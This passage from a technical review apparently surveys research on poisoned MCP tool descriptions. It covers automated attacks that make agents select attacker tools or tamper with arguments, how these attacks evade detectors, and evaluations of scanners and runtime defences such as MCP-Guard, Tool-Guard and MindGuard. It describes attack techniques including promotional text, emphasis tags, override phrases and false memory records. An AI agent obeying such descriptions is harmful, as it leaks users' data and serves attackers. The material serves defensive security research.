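As in VeriGrey's tests, each model wrote the attacks used against it, so the last column reflects both its skill at writing attacks and its resistance to them. Most of the benefit came from the first rewrite, although further rounds added up to 20 points for DeepSeek.

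Mo and colleagues compared their search with metadata that a model wrote without refinement. Refinement raised the success rate by 4 to 12 points on the four models, to between 81.4% and 95.6%. They also tested a template that orders the agent to use the tool. The search's success rate was 2 to 19 points higher than the template's on three models and 8 points lower on GPT-4o-mini. Combining the two succeeded at least 95% of the time on every model.

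ToolHijacker's advantage over templates looks much larger. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded in 96.4% of trials on MetaTool and 85.1% on ToolBench, a larger dataset, while five handwritten templates succeeded in between 0.4% and 32.1%. But the templates were largely unrelated to the user's task, so the retriever often failed to shortlist them. An agent that reads every connected tool's description has no retrieval step to filter them out. An earlier automated attack, designed to plant text in document collections, reached 80.0% on ToolBench, only five points below ToolHijacker.

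Shi and colleagues also tested the two parts of ToolHijacker's descriptions separately on one task. With only the part that explains what the tool does, the retriever shortlisted the tool every time, but GPT-4o chose it in 5% of trials. With only the part that promotes the tool, the retriever shortlisted it in 65% of trials and GPT-4o chose it in 63%, which is almost every time it was shortlisted. The 5% is a measured baseline for selection without the promotional text, and it is well below the 20% that an even split among five tools would give.

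Automated search clearly works, but how much it adds depends on the baseline. Compared with a strong fixed text, its effect ranged from a loss of 39 points (Grok 3 Mini in Sneh and colleagues' study) to a gain of 19 points (Llama 3.3 70B in Mo and colleagues' study).

An attacker may still prefer an optimised description if it looks more ordinary to users. Dai and colleagues asked 20 people to rank sets of six descriptions, one benign and five from different attacks, with 1 as the most suspicious. The descriptions from their own attack had an average rank of 4.00, almost the same as the benign ones at 4.03, while ToolHijacker's averaged 2.68. Random ranking would give an average of 3.5, so the participants weren't good at recognising the benign descriptions either. The difference between Dai and colleagues' descriptions and the benign ones wasn't significant, but with so few participants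 this is weak evidence that users can't tell them apart.

An attacker can cause harm just by getting an agent to select their tool. Mo and colleagues gave each agent a user's personal details and told it not to disclose them. The attacker's tool took those details as arguments, and agents that called the tool almost always supplied them.

### New requests and new models

An automated search keeps the description that scores highest on the requests used in the search. Part of that score may come from luck, or from a good match with the wording of those requests. Suppose ten descriptions all have a true selection rate of 20%, and the search tests each on 100 requests. The scores will vary around 20% with a standard deviation of four percentage points, and the best of the ten will average about 26%. On new requests, the selected description would drop back to 20%.

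ToolTweak's rates are the best of ten rounds, measured on the requests used in the search, so they probably include some of this inflation, but far too little to explain a rate of 81.6%. The fixed passage of praise was tried only once, so the comparison slightly favours the search.

Shi and colleagues tested ToolHijacker only on requests that had not been used in the search. On one task with GPT-4o, they varied the number of requests used in the search. One version of ToolHijacker uses an open model's internal calculations to choose which words to change. Its success rate on new requests was 32% after a search with one request and 98% after a search with seven. The version that uses only a model's answers reached at least 92% even with one request, so the risk of overfitting depends heavily on the method.

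Dai and colleagues also held back three of each tool's ten requests for testing. GPT-4o wrote all ten from the same information about the tool, so the test requests probably resemble those used in the search more closely than real users' requests would.

An attacker may also know little about the user's task or the competing tools. When Mo and colleagues tested attacks without this knowledge, success rates fell to 83.1% for Gemma 3 27B, 76.6% for Llama 3.3 70B, 39.0% for Qwen2.5-32B and 23.1% for GPT-4o-mini. ToolTweak still reached about 60% on DeepSeek without access to the requests or the competing tools.

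Descriptions often transfer to models not used in the search, but not reliably. Dai and colleagues tested theirs on four such models and averaged a success rate of 81.9%, ranging from 74.5% on an older Qwen coding model to 92.1% on GPT-5. In the same tests, ToolHijacker averaged 67.7% and the Attractive Metadata Attack 64.7%. On TSABench, ToolHijacker's success rate dropped by 32.6 percentage points when the researchers moved its descriptions from Llama 3.3 70B to the Qwen coding model.

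GPT-5 seems to have been easy to attack with several methods. On MetaTool, Dai and colleagues' search succeeded against it 90.1% of the time, ToolHijacker 88.7% and the importance tag 76.6%, so the new search does not fully explain the high rates on GPT-5.

Sneh and colleagues found that the attack's success depended more on the target model than on the model that wrote the attack. DeepSeek chose transferred tools about 60% of the time. Gemini and Llama mostly chose them 20–40% of the time, against a chance rate of 20%, so in some cases the attack had hardly any effect.

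All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier except Qwen3.8-27B, from 2026, which chose Dai and colleagues' tools in 75.2% of trials on both benchmarks. None of the four studies tested the newer Claude models that resisted almost all of Shaikh and Montaruli's attacks. That resistance might not extend to optimised descriptions, because a description that only makes a tool sound better contains no instruction that conflicts with the user's request.

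### What search adds to steering other tools

*MCP-ITP* uses 548 cases from MCPTox in which a hostile description is meant to make the agent call a legitimate tool that the user's request doesn't require. The study compares its optimised descriptions with the benchmark's original template attacks.

| Model | Template attacks | Optimised descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48.2% | 84.2% |
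| o1-mini | 59.5% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.8% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.0% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-32b, reasoning on | 45.1% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.0% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-235b, reasoning on | 32.5% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-8b, reasoning on | 20.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-32b, reasoning off | 9.5% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-235b, reasoning off | 8.0% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-8b, reasoning off | 4.3% | 7.4% |

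The average attack success rate rose from 36.5% to 53.4%. This is a substantial gain for a search that tries at most 15 versions per case and also penalises versions that a detector flags. The rates exclude invalid responses and come from a single run per setting, so small differences such as DeepSeek-R1's are not meaningful.

For some models, much of the change does not show up in the attack's success rate. The share of cases in which Gemini 2.5 Flash ignored the hostile description and used the right tool fell from 40.8% to 5.5%, yet the attack's success rate rose by less than two points. In most of the other cases, Gemini called the poisoned tool itself, called an unrelated tool or refused to respond. Users would have found the agent much less useful, even though the attacker gained little.

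All the optimised rates in the table come from searches that used Qwen3-32b to score the descriptions, so ten of the twelve settings test transfer to another model. The attacks worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo and o1-mini than on Qwen3-32b. When the researchers scored with the more capable o1-mini instead, the success rate fell in ten of the twelve settings, although the change for Gemini was negligible. They suggest that o1-mini was too easy to steer, so the search stopped before finding descriptions that also worked on more resistant models. *Subverting Tool Arguments* applies a similar search to argument tampering and tests it against defences.

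## Tests of scanners on stored descriptions

A scanner reads tool descriptions before an agent does. A registry can run one on every server it lists, and a user can run one before connecting a new server. The scanner has the tool's text but not a user's task, and it can't observe how a model reacts.

A scanner that sees only a tool's stored description has to give one verdict for every setting, though the same text can be dangerous in one and harmless in another. In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a poisoned tool with GPT-4o in two host applications, with 15 runs in each. The attack succeeded every time in fast-agent and never in the code editor Cursor. When the researchers gave fast-agent Cursor's system prompt, the success rate fell to 6.7%.

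Scanners use three main methods. Pattern rules search for particular words, phrases or formats, so they are fast but find only what someone has written a rule for. Trained classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled hostile or benign. The third method uses a language model to judge whether a description is safe. Products often combine these methods. For example, Cisco's MCP Scanner uses pattern rules, a language model and the company's own heuristics, according to *MCP-DPT* (2026), a review of MCP defences.

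### Pattern rules

Shaikh and Montaruli built their scanner from three simple checks. They ran it on the 95 tool descriptions in their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 benign descriptions from ten public servers.

| Check | Scenarios rejected, of 45 | Benign descriptions flagged, of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction patterns, such as a command followed by a tool's name | 20 | 6 |
| Encoded content | 0 | 1 |
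| More than 500 characters | 2 | 3 |
| Any of the three | 20 (44.4%) | 9 (7.2%) |

The instruction check made every detection, so the other two checks only added false alarms. With the instruction check alone, the scanner would have flagged six benign descriptions (4.8%) and still rejected 20 scenarios. Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that legitimately name another tool, for instance to tell the agent which of two file tools to use.

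Some of the 25 missed scenarios deliver their instructions outside the description, where this scanner couldn't detect them. The 44.4% detection rate therefore understates its performance on text it can read, but Shaikh and Montaruli don't give a separate rate for scenarios with hostile text in the description. Other missed scenarios had such text, but in forms that the rules didn't cover.

The false-positive rate is also uncertain. With nine alarms in 125 descriptions, the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 13%. The interval should probably be wider, because tools on the same server tend to share an author and style.

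*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) tested a stricter rule that flags text only if it contains both a command-like phrase and a sensitive term. The rule flagged none of 25 benign descriptions and missed four of eight attack techniques. With so few benign descriptions, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 14%, so the rule may not improve on the 7.2% rate. Some of the eight techniques use tool names or error messages instead of descriptions, so the result doesn't measure how often the rule detects hostile descriptions.

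A much larger test gave a worse result. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) ran Cisco's scanner on the tool lists from 1,907 agent sessions, with only its pattern rules switched on. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the sessions in which an attack took effect and 16.3% of the others, which is no better than flagging sessions at random. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the scanner because some attacks changed only the tool's code and left nothing in the text to find. The other sessions also apparently include some in which a malicious server ran but its attack did not take effect, and an alert in one of those would count as a false positive even if the description was hostile.

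In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), an analyser that looks for risky capabilities flagged 367 of 491 MCPTox samples (74.7%). One of its most frequent findings was that a tool can write files. Many harmless tools can too, so the 74.7% is hard to interpret without a false-positive rate on ordinary tools.

### Adding a classifier and a judge

*MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses all three methods in sequence. Pattern rules reject the obvious cases, a trained classifier examines what is left, and a language model then answers "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". If the answer is "unsure", the system uses the classifier's score to decide.

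The researchers publish accuracy, detection rates and precision (the share of flagged items that are hostile), but not false-positive rates. Their figures fit a test set of 432 hostile and 621 benign items, about a fifth of their collection, and the number of false alarms can be calculated from those counts.

| Scanner | Hostile items flagged, of 432 | Benign items flagged, of 621 |
|---|---|---|
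| MCP-Guard, rules only | 168 (38.9%) | 4 (0.6%) |
| MCP-Guard, rules and classifier | 406 (94.0%) | 17 (2.7%) |
| MCP-Guard, all three stages, with GPT-4o-mini as judge | 430 (99.5%) | 40 (6.4%) |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 419 (97.0%) | 36 (5.8%) |
| mcp-scan, from Invariant Labs | 370 (85.6%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| MCP-Shield, another open-source scanner | 404 (93.5%) | about 461 (74%) |

Xing and colleagues added the judge partly to reduce false alarms, but in this configuration it raised them from 17 to 40 while catching 24 more hostile items. The choice of judge matters a lot. Google's small Gemma 7B model, used alone, flagged 91% of the hostile items and 95% of the benign ones.

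The high detection rates come from a fairly easy test. The hostile items include strings of malicious computer commands, while the benign items are descriptions of real tools. A classifier can tell a command string from the description of a calendar tool without learning how a description might mislead an agent. The researchers also split each type of attack between the training and test sets, so the classifier had trained on examples similar to those in the test.

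The pattern rules' detection rate depended heavily on the choice of test items. When Xing and colleagues tested six of the rules, each on the type of attack it targets, they caught an average of 98.6% of attacks. On the mixed test set, the rules together caught 38.9%. Part of the drop occurred because the researchers had made the rules stricter to avoid false alarms.

### The same scanners on other collections

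mcp-scan did much worse in Zhao and colleagues' study. They generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack, and mcp-scan caught four. That looks like a detection rate of 3%, but only one of the 12 kinds uses hostile tool descriptions or other tool metadata. All four detections were in that group of ten. The other 110 servers attack in other ways, such as through start-up code or tool outputs, which mcp-scan mostly doesn't examine.

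The relevant rate is therefore four out of ten, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 74%. Even this interval may be too narrow, because the researchers assembled the servers from a pool of only ten malicious tools and several servers may contain the same hostile description.

They also tested AI-Infra-Guard, a Tencent scanner that uses a language model to inspect a server's code and configuration. It too caught four of the ten servers with hostile tool metadata, but it found the malicious start-up code in all ten servers that had it. Reading the code can matter even when a description looks fine. *MalTool* (2026) added malicious code to real tools without changing the interface that an agent sees, which leaves a description scanner nothing to detect.

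Both scanners also have practical drawbacks. mcp-scan has to start a server to read its descriptions, so any malicious start-up code runs before the scan is complete. AI-Infra-Guard took about ten minutes and $0.50 per server, so scanning 10,000 servers one after another would take about 69 days and cost $5,000. Zhao and colleagues scanned only malicious servers, so they could not measure either scanner's false-positive rate.

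Dai and colleagues ran MCP-Guard, MCP-Shield and Invariant Labs' scanner, which they call MCP-Scanner, on the descriptions from their comparison of tool-selection attacks. Each scanner flagged every description that had a tag marking it as important, but at most 8.5% of the descriptions from any one of the other four attacks.

The tagged descriptions were ordinary text with the tag added, so the scanners were detecting the tag and not a harmful instruction. MCP-Guard has a rule for that tag. Many of the descriptions in the other attacks only make a tool sound more useful. A scanner designed to find hidden instructions could reasonably let those through, so the low detection rates on these attacks are weaker evidence that the scanners are poor.

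Dai and colleagues also adapted a language-model judge to detect hostile tool descriptions. It caught 85.3% of ToolHijacker's descriptions on one benchmark and 78.7% on the other, but none of those from the researchers' own search. ToolHijacker's descriptions often include an explicit instruction to choose the attacker's tool, which makes them easier to recognise.

Two studies ran MCP-Shield in different configurations and got very different results, so the product's name alone does not identify what a study tested. Xing and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o-mini, counted "suspicious" verdicts as unsafe, and found that it flagged about 74% of benign items. Dai and colleagues used its default settings with Claude Sonnet 4, and it flagged almost nothing except the tagged descriptions.

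### How many alerts would be correct

How far a registry can trust an alert depends on prevalence as well as on the scanner's two rates:

share of alerts that are correct = (prevalence × detection rate) ÷ (prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

Take again a registry of 10,000 descriptions, 1% of them hostile. This prevalence is an assumption, and surveys of deployed servers are the place to look for estimates. Shaikh and Montaruli's rates would give these results:

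| | Descriptions | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 100 | 44 | 56 |
| Benign | 9,900 | 713 | 9,187 |
| Total | 10,000 | 757 | 9,243 |

Of the 757 alerts, 44 (6%) would be correct. The example is only illustrative, because the 44.4% is a rate per attack scenario and the 7.2% is a rate per description. A scenario can contain several descriptions, and the scanner rejects the scenario if it flags any one of them.

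With all three stages, MCP-Guard had a precision of 91.5% in its own test, where 41% of the items were hostile. By the same calculation, at a prevalence of 1% it would raise about 737 alerts per 10,000 descriptions, and only 100 of them (14%) would be correct. The pattern rules alone would raise 103 alerts, of which 39 (38%) would be correct, but they would miss 61 hostile descriptions, while all three stages together would miss at most one.

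Xing and colleagues' figures imply that mcp-scan would do much better, with 84% of its alerts correct. But this result depends on a false-positive rate estimated from a single false alarm among 621 benign items. The true rate could plausibly be 0.9%, in which case only about half the alerts would be correct.

How much the false alerts matter depends on what happens after an alert. If a registry's staff spent five minutes on each of the 757 alerts, they would need about 63 hours, which is a reasonable amount of work to find 44 hostile tools. Automatic blocking would remove 713 harmless tools from the registry. Warnings shown to users would be wrong 94% of the time, and users would probably learn to dismiss them.

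Human review can also fail, because a user can approve a description without seeing all of it. Rashidi shows that the text on an approval screen doesn't have to match the text the model receives.

### Why benign descriptions look hostile

Scanners for prompt injection often look for text that tells a model what to do. Such text is suspicious in an email or a web page but normal in a tool description, which developers write to guide a model.

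Dai and colleagues tried PromptLocate, a prompt-injection detector, on tool descriptions. It flagged every benign description as malicious, so they left it out of their comparison. The false alarms that Shaikh and Montaruli reported had a similar cause. A developer who writes "use the other tool for large files" is helping the agent, but the sentence has the same form as an instruction in cross-tool poisoning.

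Ordinary metadata also contains many rules. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 MCP tools and found operational constraints in 77.2% of their parameter descriptions. About 7% of the tool descriptions also had explicit security content, such as access restrictions or advice on preventing misuse. A scanner that treats strict wording or mentions of security as a warning sign will therefore flag tools from some of the more careful developers.

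Powerful tools cause another kind of false alarm. In tests reported in *VIPER-MCP*, a language-model judge in Cisco's product labelled benign tools unsafe because their descriptions mentioned powerful functions. The description of a file-deletion tool has to mention deletion, and the judge couldn't check from the description alone whether the code deleted files safely.

Better classifiers may reduce these errors. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) reports good results from BERT, a language model often used to classify text, and from a support vector classifier, an older statistical method. It found no single feature that reliably marks a description as hostile, and concluded that detection depends on the description's overall context.

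A scanner that checks stored descriptions doesn't have the user's request, whereas a defence inside a running agent does. Suppose a calendar tool's description tells the agent to call a clock tool first. This is sensible if the user wants to book something for tomorrow, since the agent needs today's date. The same instruction in a joke tool's description has no obvious purpose, and a good judge might notice the mismatch. The hard cases are those in which the extra step fits the tool's stated purpose but not what the user asked for, because a scanner can't detect that mismatch without the request.

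## Tests of defences inside running agents

A defence inside a running agent can compare the model's proposed call with the user's request, which a scanner of stored descriptions cannot do. None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested has such a defence, so they rely on the model to resist injection. Shaikh and Montaruli add that no model provider contractually guarantees this resistance, so any update could weaken it.

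Finished products may add protection, but the evidence conflicts. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) tested four kinds of tool poisoning on seven MCP clients and reports attack success rates from 0% for Claude Desktop to 100% for Cursor. Yet Zhao and colleagues' poisoned tool failed in all 15 runs in Cursor. Such results depend on the product's version, its model and the attack.

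### Reminders, repeat runs and argument checks

Three defences work around the model without changing it or the descriptions:

- *Sandwich* repeats the user's request after text from outside, to keep the model on its task.
- *MELON* runs the agent again with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the same call appears in both runs, something other than the request probably caused it.
- *Firewall* uses one language model to strip unnecessary values from the arguments of outgoing calls, and another to remove instructions from tool outputs.

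*Subverting Tool Arguments* tested all three on Qwen3.8-27B, along with a set of five detectors that scan tool descriptions. An attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's tool with the attacker's value and no active detector flags the description. The table gives success rates on cases from MCPTox. AttackMove and GRAFT are automated searches, and GRAFT comes from this study.

| Defence | Three template attacks, mean | AttackMove | GRAFT |
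|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 81.3% | 88.0% |
| Sandwich | 74.2% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| MELON | 65.9% | 68.0% | 81.3% |
| Firewall | 29.0% | 56.0% | 64.0% |
| Five detectors | 0% | 36.0% | 72.0% |
| All of these together | 0% | 25.3% | 50.7% |

The full stack stopped all the template attacks but only about half of GRAFT's, so testing it on templates alone would overstate its protection. GRAFT kept 66.7% on cases from MCP-SafetyBench and 81.2% on cases from MCP Security Bench, though the second figure is apparently 13 cases out of 16.

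The zeros for the templates also don't show how little some layers contributed. The detectors caught every template by themselves, while Sandwich made almost no difference and MELON made little. A developer who saw only the bottom row might credit all four layers with protection that came almost entirely from one.

Sandwich and MELON probably did badly because they were designed to stop hostile tool outputs. Sandwich puts its reminder next to those outputs, but tool descriptions are in the system prompt. MELON looks for calls that the agent makes whatever the user asks for, whereas argument tampering usually alters a call that the user did want. MELON did better against a model trained to write injections, cutting its success rate on MCP Security Bench from 81.2% to 37.5%.

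### Five detectors on the same attacks

The study also reports how often each detector flagged each kind of attack. These are the detection rates on the MCPTox cases, with the false-positive rates in the last column:

| Detector | Template with an emphasis tag | Template with an override phrase | Template combining several tricks | GRAFT | Benign descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco MCP Scan | 17.3% | 17.3% | 17.3% | 13.3% | 1.3% |
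| Protect AI | 33.3% | 88.0% | 84.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| MCP-Shield | 100% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 2.7% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 44.0% | 37.3% | 42.7% | 13.3% | 0% |
| At least one of the five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 18.7% | – |

A test that used only the emphasis tag would rank MCP-Shield first and PromptGuard 2 last, and a test with the override phrase would nearly reverse that order. Cisco's scanner flagged the same share for all three templates, so it was probably reacting to something other than their wording, such as the attacker's chosen value.

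Using several detectors helps against an attacker who has prepared for only one. AttackMove checks its descriptions against PromptGuard during its search. PromptGuard then flagged only 1.3% of them, but Snyk's scanner flagged 42.7%. The combination added little against GRAFT, and none of the five detectors flagged any of GRAFT's descriptions on the two smaller sets of cases.

### Tracking where information came from

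Information-flow control labels data by its source and sensitivity, then blocks tool calls that would mix differently labelled data in forbidden ways. For instance, a rule might stop an agent from sending a private file to a tool from an unknown provider. This defence doesn't depend on detecting suspicious tool descriptions.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A2M*, tested a version modelled on an existing system called FIDES. It treats the outputs of third-party tools as untrusted and local files and settings as confidential, and checks each later call against its rules. Their attack has two stages. An optimised name and description attract the call, and the tool's output then tries to redirect the agent. With GLM-4.6 as the agent's model, the results were as follows:

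| Attacker's goal | ASR without the defence | ASR with the defence | Tasks in which the defended agent still called the hostile tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain a secret key | 65.9% | 20.6% | 82.4% |
| Add the attacker's server to the agent's settings | 64.3% | 22.9% | 85.7% |
| Make the user's task fail | 92.9% | 11.1% | 80.6% |

A fourth attack, meant to run up the user's bill, multiplied the cost of a task by 32.4 without the defence and by 9.0 with it.

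The agent still chose the hostile tool in most tasks, but far fewer of those choices led to the attacker's goal. This is good evidence for limiting what an agent can do after it has picked a hostile tool. It is less informative about attacks in which the description alone causes the harm, because in this test the tool's output delivered the final instructions.

The percentages imply 41 or 42 tasks per goal without the defence but only 34 to 36 with it, and Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. Even if every missing task had been a successful attack, the three attack success rates with the defence would have been about 34%, 36% and 24%, so the defence would still have helped a lot. The researchers don't report how many ordinary tasks the agent completed with the defence on, so its effect on normal use is unknown.

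Information-flow control also relies on correct labels, which a hostile tool description can corrupt. *MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using CaMeL, which has a trusted planner write the plan and then tracks the data used in it. Suppose a rule requires an email's recipient to come from the user. The planner reads tool descriptions as well as the user's request, so it may copy a recipient from a description into the plan. CaMeL then labels that address as the user's own, and the email passes the check. The paper bases this argument on CaMeL's design and does not measure how often such an attack succeeds.

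### Isolating tools from each other's descriptions

Tool-Guard, a defence from Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, tries to prevent cross-tool poisoning by keeping the hostile description apart from the tool it targets. Suppose that a user asks for the weather and a joke tool's description tells the agent to open the calendar first. Tool-Guard would work like this:

1. All the tools start in one list, and a second list, for tools that may be under another tool's influence, is empty.
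2. The model proposes a next step from each list separately. It can also answer that no tool in the list is suitable.
3. The model proposes opening the calendar. Before the call runs, a language model checks whether the tool fits the user's task, and whether the arguments come from the user's request or from earlier results.
4. The calendar has nothing to do with the weather, so the call fails the check and doesn't run. The calendar tool moves to the second list.
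5. The model plans again. It can now see the joke tool's description or the calendar tool, but not both at once, so it has no reason to open the calendar and calls the weather tool.

The calendar remains available if the user needs it later. To prevent endless loops, Tool-Guard allows three attempts at the same call.

Shi, Wang and colleagues tested Tool-Guard on 97 AgentDojo tasks, with GPT-4o choosing the tool calls. Since AgentDojo has no malicious tools, they added hostile instructions to the descriptions of rarely used tools. They report that about 40% of the tools were poisoned, although their counts for the four task suites give 44% to 50%. The attacker's goals were to send money, forward emails, leak messages and book a hotel.

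They also ran five other defences. Two, DRIFT and Progent, generate security rules for each task and block calls that break them. Each cell gives the rate without the defence, then with it.

| Defence | ASR | Utility with no attack | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the system prompt | 42.3% → 19.6% | 80.4% → 76.3% | 44.3% → 64.9% |
| Removing tools irrelevant to the task | 42.3% → 10.3% | 78.4% → 69.1% | 48.5% → 55.7% |
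| Repeating the user's request | 39.2% → 43.3% | 76.3% → 85.6% | 50.5% → 57.7% |
| DRIFT | 20.6% → 24.7% | 76.3% → 68.0% | 54.6% → 44.3% |
| Progent | 32.0% → 19.6% | 73.2% → 43.3% | 48.5% → 13.4% |
| Tool-Guard | 43.3% → 2.1% | 76.3% → 72.2% | 54.6% → 58.8% |

Tool-Guard reduced the number of successful attacks across 97 tasks from 42 to two. These overall figures understate the improvement where attacks were a real threat, because 40 of the tasks are in the office suite, where only two attacks worked even without a defence. In the other three suites, successful attacks fell from 40 of 57 tasks to one. The researchers attribute the attacks that still succeeded to requests that resemble the attacker's goal, such as summarising an article and sending it to a colleague.

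The four-point loss of utility with no attack may be noise, since this utility had a standard deviation of 4.3 points over five runs with Tool-Guard. On four other models, Tool-Guard cut attack success rates from between 4.1% and 52.6% to at most 1.0%. The researchers also report negligible attack success rates for five OpenAI models on ASB (Agent Security Bench), which has ten scenarios and over 400 tools.

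Further tests suggest that the checks stop the attacks and the separate lists preserve the agent's ability to complete tasks. When the researchers kept only the checks, the attack success rate stayed at 2.1%, but the agent completed 55.7% of tasks with no attack and 26.8% under attack. The planning prompt in the paper's appendix includes both lists in a single request, with an instruction to choose from one. If the experiments used that prompt, the model could still see the hostile description, so the isolation was incomplete and the checks were even more important than the design suggests.

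On GPT-4o-mini with no attack present, Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) as an undefended agent and took about 3.7 times as long. Progent took 1.2 times as long as the undefended agent, and DRIFT took 7.3 times as long. Removing irrelevant tools was the only defence that reduced token use, because the model had fewer descriptions to read. It might suit a developer who can accept an attack success rate of 10% and some failed tasks.

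### Defences that block too much

Progent's results show that a defence's performance on one attack channel can be a misleading guide to its performance on another. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that, in Progent's own evaluation on AgentDojo, the defence cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, while utility with no attack fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. That evaluation also used GPT-4o, but AgentDojo's standard attacks arrive in tool outputs. In the test with hostile descriptions, Progent stopped fewer than half of the attacks and lowered utility with no attack by 30 percentage points.

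The comparison isn't entirely fair to Progent or DRIFT, because Shi, Wang and colleagues added text designed to mislead the part of each defence that writes its rules. Their main test of Tool-Guard used no such text. The undefended rates in the table differ partly for this reason, so the table can't support an exact ranking of the defences.

Blocking tool calls can make an agent almost useless. *AgentBouncer* (2026) tests defences for coding agents, including one under which attacks through a malicious tool succeeded 12.9% of the time. With no attack present, the agent using that defence completed one of 85 coding tasks, while agents using other defences in the comparison completed between 64% and 76%. The defence blocked about 72% of harmless tool calls. These attacks may not have used the tool's description, but the low attack success rate would be just as misleading in a test of attacks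 that did.

### Inspecting the model's attention

MindGuard, the defence presented in *MINDGUARD*, checks the model's attention weights for signs that the wrong tool description influenced a call. These weights determine how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next piece the model writes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that when a poisoned description changed a call, the model usually gave that description a lot of attention, even though it never called the poisoned tool.

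MindGuard first discards tokens that attract attention whatever they mean. It then squares and adds up the remaining attention scores to estimate each description's influence, and calculates a ratio for every tool that the model did not call:

ratio = influence of the uncalled tool ÷ (influence of the user's request + influence of the called tool)

If a clock tool had an influence of 0.6 on a weather call, against 0.3 for the user's request and 0.2 for the weather tool, the ratio of the clock tool's influence to the other two combined would be 1.2. With a threshold of 0.9, MindGuard would flag the call and name the clock tool as the source. It calculates influence separately for the choice of tool and for the arguments, so it can also detect argument tampering.

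The researchers tested it on attacks from MCPTox with five open models, two of them with reasoning both on and off. For Qwen3-8b with reasoning off, the threshold had these effects:

| Threshold | Poisoned calls detected | False positives when a hostile description was present but had no effect | False positives when all descriptions were benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 38.9% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 13.1% | 1.5% |
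| 0.7 | 94.1% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 91.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

The paper's headline figure for MindGuard is an average precision (precision summarised over all thresholds) of 94% to 99%, measured with harmless calls from a clean dataset. When the harmless calls come from agents that had read a hostile description and ignored it, the range is 81.6% to 98.1%. The clean dataset is closer to everyday use, but the harder test better measures whether MindGuard detects a description's influence and not just its presence.

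When MindGuard detected an attack, it identified the tool responsible in at least 95.5% of cases with every model. It added less than a second per call and used no extra tokens. MindGuard needs the model's attention scores, which people who use a commercial model over the internet can't see, so only the provider could run it on such a model. All the models tested were small, with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

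MindGuard's rule treats any strong influence from an uncalled tool as suspect, so legitimate references between tools could also cause false alarms. The low false-positive rates on clean data may not hold for servers whose tools often refer to each other.

### Checking descriptions against the code

Another approach is to stop trusting the provider's description. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates a new one from the tool's code in three steps. The program first finds the code that the tool can reach and removes the rest. It then deletes comments, shortens long names and filters out promotional words, and a language model writes a description from the resulting code. Finally, an agent tests the claims in the description, and the program removes any that turn out to be false.

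In one case, the model wrote in a spreadsheet tool's description that the tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. When the agent tried a formula without one, the tool returned an error, so the program corrected the description.

Ye and colleagues rewrote the descriptions of 52 tools from 12 MCP servers and gave an agent 208 tasks. The agent completed 84.1% of the tasks with the original descriptions and 87.7% with the new ones, averaged over the four models that wrote them. Half the tasks were based on the new descriptions, which may have slightly favoured the rewritten versions, but rewriting at least did not reduce the overall completion rate. Rewriting each description with Gemini 3 Flash took 26 seconds and cost about one cent.

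The new descriptions also helped agents tell good tools from bad ones. When the agent had to choose between a tool and a copy with one feature disabled, it picked the worse copy 18.8% of the time. When the copy lacked only its security checks, the agent picked it 41.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. An agent could still easily choose an unsafe tool that does its ordinary job well.

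This defence needs the source code. The researchers dropped eight of the 20 servers they sampled because these were remote or required paid accounts. A user can't confirm that a remote server runs its published code. The defence's last step also runs the tool, so a cautious user would want to run it in a sandbox.

Rewording the provider's text without looking at the code takes less work but is a much weaker defence. Li and colleagues tested it against the first stage of *A2M*. Across five models, the average share of tasks in which agents called the hostile tool fell only from 80.7% to 72.5%, and for Qwen3-Max the share rose from 75.6% to 85.3%. A paraphrase can keep a false claim that a tool is the best one available, whereas a description based on the code should leave it out.

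A host can also tell the agent to check a tool's code. In *Weighing the Envelope*, Han (2026) tested this with a malicious tool that claimed to report a computer's status but ran the attacker's commands. A label attached to the tool told the agent to inspect the tool's code before using it and to refuse if it couldn't. The label cut the share of trials in which the agent did not refuse from 90.6% to 9.4%. A label of the same length without the instruction had almost no effect.

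The effect shrank when Han also planted a false record in the agent's memory saying that the user had already approved the tool. The rate then rose to 61.7%, and a note telling the agent not to treat old records as permission reduced it to 4.4%. The label could override the false memory with GLM, but usually not with DeepSeek or MiniMax. With harmless tools, the label led agents to use system commands instead, which could create other risks.

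### Training the model to resist

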